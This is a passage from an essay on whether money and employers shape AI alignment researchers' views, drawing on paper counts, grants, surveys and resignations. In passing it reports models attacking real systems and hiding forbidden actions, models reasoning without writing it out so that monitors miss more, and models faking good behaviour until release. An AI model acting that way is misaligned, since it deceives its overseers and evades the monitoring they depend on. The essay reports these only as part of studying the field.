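### Which of these conditions alignment meets

No theory gives the size of the alignment problem in the way that relativity gave the strength of a gravitational wave, so nobody can calculate how far current methods fall short of what a superintelligent system would require. Confident estimates of whether alignment is tractable, whether optimistic or pessimistic, are therefore closer to Dostert's and Bar-Hillel's than to Weiss's. The most defensible pessimistic claim is probably the modest one that no method available today would work.

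Alignment research does have some milestones. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a hidden flaw and then challenge another team to find it, a test much like LIGO's fake signal. Without such tests they face Collins's circle, because when a lie detector finds no lies, the model may be honest or the detector may be bad. But for the test to be useful, the planted flaw has to resemble a real one. LIGO's team knew from relativity what a real signal should look like, whereas alignment researchers have to guess what deception by a much more capable system would look like. The 80% fallacy applies here too, since a method that catches most of today's failures may miss the few that matter most.

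Alignment has critics who compete for the same budget. People who think interpretability or debate will fail often want funders to support theory or a halt to AI development instead, and they may also be the people best able to find the flaws. Their criticisms, like Tyson's, deserve to be judged on the evidence. A sceptic in Garwin's position, with the expertise to judge a research programme and no rival programme to fund, would be even more useful, particularly if they changed their mind after examining it.

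## Grant records and insiders' accounts of alignment research

Papers and grant records show what alignment researchers have worked on and who paid for it, though nobody can yet measure how much of the problem they have solved. Insiders have also described, mostly on forums and to journalists, how jobs and grants affect their choices. The records are more reliable than this testimony, but they don't show motives. Many papers on one topic could mean that funders favour it, that it is easy to publish on, or that it matters most.

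### What the companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best. They looked for research on building AI that was unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, which is somewhat broader than alignment. They went through the companies' websites, then searched a large preprint archive for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies.

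| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on human judgments, even when outputs are hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Read a model's workings from its internal numbers | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
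| Honesty | Get models to report accurately what they know | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build AI in ways that make safety easier to prove | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build flawed models on purpose to study the flaw | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 |

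The top four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three, since the technique that made chatbots helpful began as safety research. But the same category includes debate between AI systems, which could take years to produce benefits, and the researchers expected companies to invest less in it. They also expected companies to study safety evaluations, but warned that a company has a reason to make its own tests too easy.

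"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" lists model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as topics that had few or no papers and that companies had little reason to take up. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model as a model organism may alarm the public, encourage regulation and give a future plaintiff proof that it knew of the danger. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to say who is to blame. Safety by design is a long-term bet that won't improve the next product.

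These counts are rough. The first version of the study left out relevant papers because of faulty code. The corrected version still excludes some of DeepMind's research on how AI systems interact, because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

Two years later, the companies have taken up at least one of the three topics. Anthropic now offers mentors in model organisms, as well as in control, through a fellowship that more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of companies' staff out of their analysis, which may be why they missed this. The incentives may also have changed. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies increasingly need to find out why models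 misbehave and explain it to the public. Safety by design, however, still gets most of its visible support from governments and philanthropists.

On 3 December, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

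This could be problem choice, since both teams have moved to questions whose answers their employers can use soon. But one of Lindsey's reasons should also persuade a researcher with no employer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading that reasoning may miss more. Both teams said openly that they had changed direction, which is some evidence that a funded programme can give up its original promise.

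### Where grants went in 2026

Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, combines public sources, so it misses grants that donors keep private. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of the field's donors, says its author didn't know the total of those private grants.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes four large grants from a year when the funder expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety. Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, got $160 million. Redwood Research, which works on control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

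More than half of that money is for theory or mathematics, and the mapping found no company papers on Redwood's speciality. A funder that wanted only easy or commercially useful research would be unlikely to choose these recipients. However, Coefficient Giving chose to publicise these examples, so they may not be typical.

Coefficient Giving has also been approving grants faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's took 12 days from the first conversation. If grantmakers disagree about what is tractable, requiring fewer approvals may lead to a wider variety of grants. It also means that one person's opinion can decide whether a project is funded, when several people would once have discussed it.

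Britain's Alignment Project, run by the government institute UK AISI, has made its first 60 grants. UK AISI puts total support at £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, and in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* it says it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier labs. The companies may therefore be paying outsiders to study some of what they neglect themselves, but OpenAI's contribution is less than a twentieth of Resolution's grant.

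Fellowships influence which topics newcomers learn first. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected projects from four fellowships and labelled each by theme, treating a project as a bet by whoever offers it. Totals by theme depend heavily on the labelling. SPAR, one of the four, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One project, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, has the labels "alignment", "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability", so it could count once or three times. Another, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, has little to do with alignment.

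Fellowship organizers can also correct an imbalance. After an earlier cohort, MATS planned to move its research away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

### How much is too much?

Judging whether a topic is over-represented requires knowing how much work on it there should be. Paper counts are a poor guide even to how much effort a topic gets. Suppose two topics have ten researchers each, and researchers on the easier topic publish four papers a year each while those on the harder one publish one. The easier topic will account for 80% of the papers but only half of the researchers.

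A comparison between researchers with different employers would be more useful. Delaney and colleagues counted only company papers, so their study can't show whether 39% on human feedback is unusual. If universities and nonprofits had devoted, say, 15% of their safety papers to it over the same period, company incentives would be a likely explanation for the difference, though companies also have more human raters and better models. Comparing the topics of funded and rejected applications would isolate the effect of grants, but funders seldom publish that information.

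Even then, someone would have to decide which mix of topics was best, and researchers disagree about that for reasons unrelated to money. The available counts show that companies publish a lot on commercially useful topics, but not that they publish too much. Commercial incentives alone also don't easily explain the work on interpretability, which was the second most common topic although its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain why it wrote most of the interpretability papers.

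### Do jobs and grants discourage ambition?

In May 2026, Braun complained that jobs and funding were biased against ambitious research. Shlegeris disagreed about funding but agreed about jobs, because many are at AI companies, which end up pushing people towards problems that are important at the moment.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said that, over the previous year, the organisation had made at least $40 million of grants for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. That is about 11% of the $351 million it committed to AI safety in 2025, although the two periods don't quite match and the larger sum includes security and training. The grantmaker said this didn't settle how far funders discourage ambition, but thought it limited how strong the effect could be. The total doesn't show how many ambitious proposals failed, or how many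 people never wrote one.

Braun conceded that funders would find this hard to fix, and said the same was probably true of every field. Ambitious projects often have no short-term milestones, and applicants may have no track record. Another commenter estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of them had strong opinions and favourite projects. On this account, ambitious work loses out because it is hard to assess, not because funders want good news.

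Pay may matter more than grants. Braun gave the example of Steven Byrnes, who has funding to study how to align AI that works like a brain. Braun guessed that Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious safety research at a lab. If many people take such offers, the labs will change what the field works on, even if funders reject no proposals.

All three sources have a personal interest in the matter. Shlegeris runs one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees, the grantmaker was defending their employer's record, and Braun was praising people who had taken the kind of risk he admires. The $40 million figure is the most useful part of the exchange because outsiders can check it as the grants become public.

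Insiders' accounts are mostly about what the companies let employees publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that expecting a refusal "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought this had probably changed.

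These accounts come from a few people at one company, not all of whom gave their names. But they describe a plausible way for publication rules to affect which problems researchers choose. Researchers avoid a subject because they expect that they won't be able to publish the work. Companies do publish some embarrassing findings, such as Anthropic's reports on its own models' attacks.

Some people in the field go further and argue that the field's general sense of how hard alignment is comes largely from the labs' incentives, because the labs employ more than half of its talent. They think it might have been better for several older disciplines to study the problem separately, even with worse tools, because a company couldn't sway them all so easily. The share of talent is a guess, and even if it is right, it wouldn't show that lab employees are more hopeful than others or that outsiders copy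 their opinions. Finding that out would require asking people with different employers the same question.

### Insularity and the pull towards alarm

Transformer reports that funders, safety researchers and lab employees are often friends, housemates or partners, especially around San Francisco and London. It warns that such a group may mistake shared opinions for truth. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so in at least this case a funder has paid for criticism of the community it supports.

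The article's main example is interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks has worked on a rival way of examining what goes on inside models, so his criticism, like Tyson's of LIGO, comes from a competitor. The subject also had attractions besides money. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote half-jokingly that researchers had taken it up because students needed advisers, funders needed grant recipients and there was free pizza.

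A close community can also exaggerate danger. A paper described in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Some of those researchers badly wanted the apes to talk, and they read too much into the apes' gestures. The paper argues that people who already fear AI may make the same mistake with a model's odd behaviour, and that a small, overlapping group has written most of the scheming papers.

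Critics make the same charge against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field. They argue that its donors give because they are afraid, so it could hardly announce that alignment was going well. The charge is reasonable, but MIRI's history only partly fits it. For years MIRI asked for money to solve alignment with mathematics. Delaney and colleagues note that it then moved away from that research because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. If MIRI had cared only about income, it would have had good reason to keep promising a solution.

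The timing also counts against the charge, because MIRI lost hope in its own research when it had little need of new donors. Large cryptocurrency donations in 2021 let it go without a public fundraiser until late 2025. The charge is stronger now that MIRI mainly campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Its staff would find it hard to report good news about alignment, and donors who became more hopeful have probably stopped giving.

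### The pessimists who got $160 million

Resolution's existence is evidence that researchers don't have to profess optimism to get funding. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at UK AISI and had helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Other founders came from the team that ran the Alignment Project, so they had experience with grant applications from the funder's side.

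Resolution, first called Sequent, included the heading "Alignment is not on track" in its launch post. In the text, the founders were more cautious and wrote that it was unclear whether alignment would be ready by the time superintelligence arrived, perhaps within a few years. They thought the labs' experiments were unlikely to give anyone confidence before training such a system. They admitted that they knew of no approach, including theirs, that was highly likely to succeed on its own.

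The founders plan to look for reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. One kind of reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training goes on long enough with enough data. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then make actual training match those assumptions as closely as they can. AI models would do much of the work, although the founders aren't confident that this will succeed in time either.

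Resolution set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. In July 2026, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it got $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far.

The extra $52 million does not depend on encouraging results. Resolution says it will use the grant to make progress or "to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". The founders decided against joining a lab partly because they might find only obstacles. In that case, they wrote, "We might need to yell", which is easier from outside a lab.

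Expressing doubt does not always prevent researchers from getting funded. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date went to people who had told it publicly that the field might not be ready and that their own ideas could all fail.

Resolution's founders did not say that more money would be useless. They are pessimistic but have a plan, and the two-sided funding case predicts that a funder will reward that combination. Their doubts about the labs even help their application, because those doubts imply that nobody else will do the work.

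The founders also had unusually strong reputations. A graduate student with the same opinions would not have received $108 million, and might not have received even a stipend. The grant shows that a funder will fund doubters it trusts, but one case can't show how it treats other doubters.

Resolution may face more pressure later. It hopes to raise at least ten times its original target if it demonstrates success with automated research, and it plans to fund most of its growth in staff and computing with that money. By then it could have 40 to 80 employees whose jobs depend on the next round. If it reports only obstacles and still gets a large renewal, that will be much better evidence than the first grant that a funder tolerates bad news.

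### What the collapse of FTX could have shown

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, some alignment researchers lost their funding and others did not, for reasons unrelated to how hard alignment is. Economists call this a natural experiment, because events divide people into groups much as an experimenter would. It was a rare chance to see whether researchers' stated beliefs change when their funding changes, but nobody appears to have published a study of it.

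Existing records could be used to study whether the collapse of FTX made its grantees less hopeful about alignment. The FTX Future Fund listed many of its grants publicly, and alignment researchers publish dated posts on forums. Readers who didn't know who had funded whom could rate how hopeful each researcher sounded in the six months before the collapse and the six months after. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FTX grantees fell from 45 to 39 on a 100-point scale, while researchers with other funders fell from 44 to 42. The second group's 2-point fall would be an estimate of the change among researchers generally, leaving a 4-point fall among FTX grantees that might be due to losing the money.

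After FTX collapsed, researchers who had knowingly told it what it wanted to hear would probably have changed their statements to suit the next funder, while those who had convinced themselves would probably have changed little at first. But it isn't clear that FTX had been rewarding optimism. Seven weeks before the collapse, its Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change the fund's estimate of the risk from AI, in either direction.

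Other events would make the results hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes ChatGPT's effect only if both groups reacted to it in the same way. Open Philanthropy was also raising its standards for grants at the time, so the comparison group had reason to worry about money too. Some people also left effective altruism because they were ashamed of its link with a fraud.

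There may also have been too few grantees who wrote regularly about alignment. If each group had 40 people, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 12 points, a difference of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance, so the 4-point effect in the example would probably go undetected.

Without confidential estimates from before the collapse, a study of old posts also couldn't separate strategic statements from sincere ones.

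## Surveys and resignations: do alignment beliefs follow the employer?

Researchers have little reason to misstate their views in an anonymous survey, because no grant or job depends on their answers. If people with different employers answered differently, their beliefs would probably differ too. But no published survey seems to have both asked how hard alignment is and compared the answers by who pays the respondent.

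### What AI researchers say about danger

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) covers a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of nearly all its power, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. Neither AI Impacts' summary nor Alexander compares the answers by employer.

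AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part in 2024, so the response rate must have been below 10%. According to the same page, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 survey, offered them $50 each, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% replied. Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question, which asked about AI advances in general, advances within the next 100 years, or humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. The 2024 figure may therefore show a small rise in concern or none.

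AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023 and found a median of at least 5% in both. This is weak evidence that employers make no difference. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so two groups can differ a good deal and still have the same median. "Industry" also covers every company that publishes AI research, most of which are not frontier labs.

Worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about AI's future, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

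Critics have asked whether money influenced the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question and pointed to effective altruism's interest in the subject. AI Impacts replied that funding for such surveys had been easy to find, so it had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents. That answers the charge that AI Impacts bent its results to get paid, but it doesn't rule out selection, since funders who care about extinction may be why this survey exists and others don't.

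In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a majority of those asked about the alignment problem thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. The answer about value is closer to a judgment about tractability, and it shows that people who call a problem hard and important may still not recommend working on it now.

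### What changes with the question, and with the employer

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got very different results by asking a different question. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey; the final sample is 4.3% of those invited. When they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of answers concerned existential risk and 4% concerned alignment and control. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often.

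These results are compatible with AI Impacts'. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But a reader who saw only one of the surveys would get a badly incomplete idea of what AI researchers think.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers in universities, firms and the public sector. Those in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. The paper reports no difference between sectors on alignment or existential risk, but so few people named either that it could easily have missed a modest difference.

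O'Donovan and colleagues think their results fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. But they measured how much researchers differ from one another, and people can disagree while each of them is certain. Researchers were also more positive than the public, with 87% thinking AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a British public survey.

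These samples include few frontier lab employees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, included only nine people from frontier companies, too few to compare with the 102 from universities.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) made employer a main point of comparison. They invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to 25, including seven from frontier companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research, not how hard alignment is. Frontier company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

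The interviewees offered several explanations for this divide. Some at the labs said that "deep believers" in powerful AI often leave academia to join them. Others said that lab researchers had learned from watching models improve from the inside and seeing earlier objections fail. Sceptics said that labs exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Money can also discourage talk of powerful AI. One lab researcher said academics avoided the subject partly for fear of losing funding, and an academic said that raising it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

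The four former lab researchers had mixed views. Leaving may have made them less confident, or less confident researchers may have been more likely to leave. Field and colleagues found ten of their participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so even the main divide needs confirming in a larger sample.

### Surveys of alignment researchers

Surveys of people who work on alignment are rarer and smaller. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20%. The question bears on tractability more directly than most survey questions do, because it implies that more research could have prevented the loss.

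The median for the second question, on losses caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, was 30%. A commenter on Bensinger's report, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, said these estimates looked notably higher than those of many others, including AI Impacts' respondents. Selection would produce such a gap, since people who consider AI dangerous have more reason to work on making it safe. But the specialists may also have been more worried because they knew more. Forty-four people are too few for a reliable comparison between employers.

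AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 100 alignment researchers in 2024. Most disagreed that the field was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human-level general ability. The survey is good evidence that paid researchers can doubt the field's progress, at least when answering a survey. It doesn't show whether lab employees doubted that progress less than people on grants did.

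A newer survey is harder to connect to alignment. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could want this because they think alignment is hopeless, or because they think it is solvable but needs a few more years.

### Are outsiders as worried as insiders?

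Alexander wrote in October 2026 to rebut the idea that AI companies talk about extinction to promote their products or to win regulations that shut out competitors. He argues that experts without company ties are just as concerned as those with them. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and public warnings from prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

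He also argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate with MIRI's founder in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Anthropic's commercial interests can't have created a belief he held eight years before the company existed.

This is a strong reply to the theory that companies invented the danger, but a weaker test of whether employers affect beliefs. A survey of mostly academics shows that academics are worried, but Alexander would need company researchers' answers to the same question to show that both groups are equally worried. He also counts Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, while saying that Hinton quit a job at Google. And because people choose their employers, the two groups could end up equally worried even if employers had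 changed people's minds. This could happen if those most afraid of AI refuse to work at a lab, while the lab's culture makes its staff more afraid.

Being worried about AI is also different from thinking alignment is intractable. As a simplification, the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is

chance that superhuman AI arrives × chance that alignment then fails

Suppose an academic thinks there is a 20% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and a 50% chance that alignment would fail if it did. A lab researcher thinks the chances are 80% and 12.5%. Both would report a 10% risk in a survey, although the academic thinks failure is four times as likely once such a system exists. These numbers are invented, but Field and colleagues found that lab researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research. If lab researchers also think superhuman AI is more likely than academics do,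 then equal concern in the two groups would suggest that lab researchers are more hopeful about alignment.

A claim that alignment is unsolvable may also be weaker than it sounds. Großmann (2026), who works at a German research centre, argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. He cites proofs that no procedure can check every sufficiently powerful program for properties of this kind. He accepts that these are worst-case results, that narrow problems may be solvable, and that alignment research remains an important way to control risk. A lab researcher who calls alignment solvable probably means that a method could be good enough in practice, which the proofs don't rule out. If a survey asked both of them whether alignment is "solvable", their answers would differ, but the disagreement might be mostly about what the word means.

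### People who left

Researchers who change jobs provide a crude before-and-after comparison. If employers shape beliefs, people should become more worried after they leave a lab. In the best-known departures, however, the researchers were already worried before they left.

Hinton worked at Google for a decade and left in May 2023, aged 75. He said he had changed his mind in the preceding months, after seeing what large language models could do, and that he left to speak freely about the danger. Alexander reports that Hinton now puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. There is no public figure for any equity he gave up, but Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, so he could afford to leave.

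Daniel Kokotajlo had written about AI takeover for years before he joined OpenAI in 2022. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. While at OpenAI, he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, but that is little evidence of whether his job changed his view of the technology.

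Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its shares began trading. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Alexander estimates that he was likely giving up millions of dollars in equity, depending on how many of his shares he had already earned. He left because he thought the companies were "gambling with our lives", so the belief again came before his departure.

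Coxon also wrote, in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers among his former colleagues choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, some insiders deliberately understate their worry in public. He is one witness with a strong opinion, but he had worked at both companies. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, likewise described growing alarm inside the industry.

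Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50/50. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he backed Coxon and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The models had changed enormously in the five years since he left OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for his alarm than his change of employer.

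These cases show that a salary and a large shareholding don't always prevent alarm or stop people from acting on it. They can't show how often money does prevent alarm, because an employee gradually reassured by equity would have no reason to resign and no article would be written about them. Resigning also has rewards, such as public attention and a new career in advocacy, though few people would expect these to be worth millions of dollars. None of the four left because they had concluded that alignment was impossible.

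### People who became more hopeful

Some researchers have moved the other way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. He thinks current methods will be enough because developers can fail many times, learn from each failure and still be fine. In a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he praised Anthropic's work and suggested the company should continue it while the rest of the field did something else.

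His case is the opposite of Coxon's, because he gave up a job that depended on alignment needing more work. His departure also shows a selection effect, since a 2026 survey of alignment researchers would miss this optimist and make the field look slightly more pessimistic than when he was in it.

David Dalrymple directs an AI safety research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction if alignment research made no further progress, from 40–50% to 5–8%. His employer can't explain the change, because he had the same one before and after. The lower estimate also weakens the case for his own programme, which makes it more credible as a sincere opinion but doesn't show that it is correct.

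### Lab researchers who call alignment hard

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's alignment methods work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, he wrote that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that researchers have not yet encountered the hard parts. He also reviewed three ways that training could produce a dangerous model. In early 2024, he had estimated the probability that each would lead to catastrophe.

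The first risk was that learning to predict text would by itself create a misaligned system. He had put this at 5–10% and now puts it at 1–5%, because models have stayed predictors as they grew. The second, at 10–15%, was that further training would bring out a misaligned character from the many that a model can imitate. This has happened, but so far these characters have been easy to catch because they tend to write down their intentions. The third, at 20–25%, was that training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, would reward them for gathering money and power. A model with long-term goals of its own would then have a reason to fake good behaviour until its developers released it. He considered this the most worrying of the three and thought it had barely been tested.

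Hubinger lowered one estimate and kept his main worry, which looks more like following evidence than defending a position. He wrote the first version for colleagues inside Anthropic, so it wasn't just public relations. Still, his conclusion is fairly comfortable for an employee, since he calls for more research of the kinds Anthropic does and doesn't call for the company to stop. He also wrote that building deliberately flawed models is critical for "producing the evidence that the hard problems are real". A commenter asked whether good experiments shouldn't be equally able to show that the problems *aren't* real.

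Other lab employees have said similar things. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher gave a similar figure for the next ten years.

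Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, isn't paid by a lab, but he agrees with Leike and Hubinger about where the difficulty lies. He told Transformer that methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. If a lab's money strongly affected its researchers' views of difficulty, he should disagree with them more. But their agreement may partly reflect a shared circle, since these people read and comment on each other's drafts. Hubinger's post, for example, thanks Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris, among many others, for feedback.

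In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development. Signing did not necessarily take courage, since Amodei has called for much the same thing. Yet 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, nearly a quarter, did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026). A researcher who studies lab employees' beliefs from interviews and blog posts will miss people who share their opinions only anonymously.

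### A study that follows people from job to job

The best way to find out whether beliefs follow the employer would be a panel study. It would ask the same several hundred alignment researchers, drawn from labs, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, the same questions every six months. As with a study of grant applicants, an independent body would need to hold the answers and keep surveying people who left the field. That body would publish only group averages.

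Participants would separately estimate how likely alignment is to be solvable at all, how likely it is to be solved in time, and how much difference more money would make. They would also forecast when superhuman AI will arrive, so that a change in that forecast would not be mistaken for a change in their view of alignment.

The timing of any change in belief would help show what caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers who move from a nonprofit to a lab rate the chance of success at 40% a year before the move, 40% just before it and 46% a year after, while those who stay remain at 40%. The new job probably contributed to the rise. If the movers had already reached 46% before they left, growing optimism probably led them to take the job.

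A rise in optimism after joining a lab could still be honest learning, because labs give people access to better models and unpublished results. The study could check this by paying participants for accurate predictions of specific safety test results due in the next six months. If people who joined labs became both more hopeful and better at forecasting, they had probably learned something. If their forecasts didn't improve, self-persuasion would be a more likely explanation for their hope, though skill at predicting these tests may have little bearing on judgments about superintelligence.

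The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 500 people take part, a tenth of them change funder in a year, and individual estimates typically shift by about 12 points for many reasons. The study would then have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points. But the 50 movers would include people joining labs, leaving labs and switching between grants, and each group might need its own comparison, so the study would probably have to run for several years.

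Something similar already exists for AI forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters, mainly about AI's progress and effects. Adding a few questions about alignment and recording each participant's source of income would cost far less than starting a new panel. The organisers would need to publish the exact wording of the questions with the results. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* argued that its summary had misreported one question by turning the answers into probabilities the experts had not given.

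Spring 2027 will bring an unusually good opportunity to test whether owning shares in an AI company makes employees more hopeful about alignment. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell most of their shares until then, when the restriction lifts for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of alignment. Selling would make their savings less dependent on the company's success. If their stake had been making them more hopeful, their private estimates of alignment's tractability might fall over the following year compared with those of OpenAI employees, provided that OpenAI was still unlisted. Some would keep their shares, and any fall might be small or slow. To make the comparison, researchers would need to survey both groups before the restriction lifts.

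## Trials of remedies: what reduces the effect of money on scientific judgment

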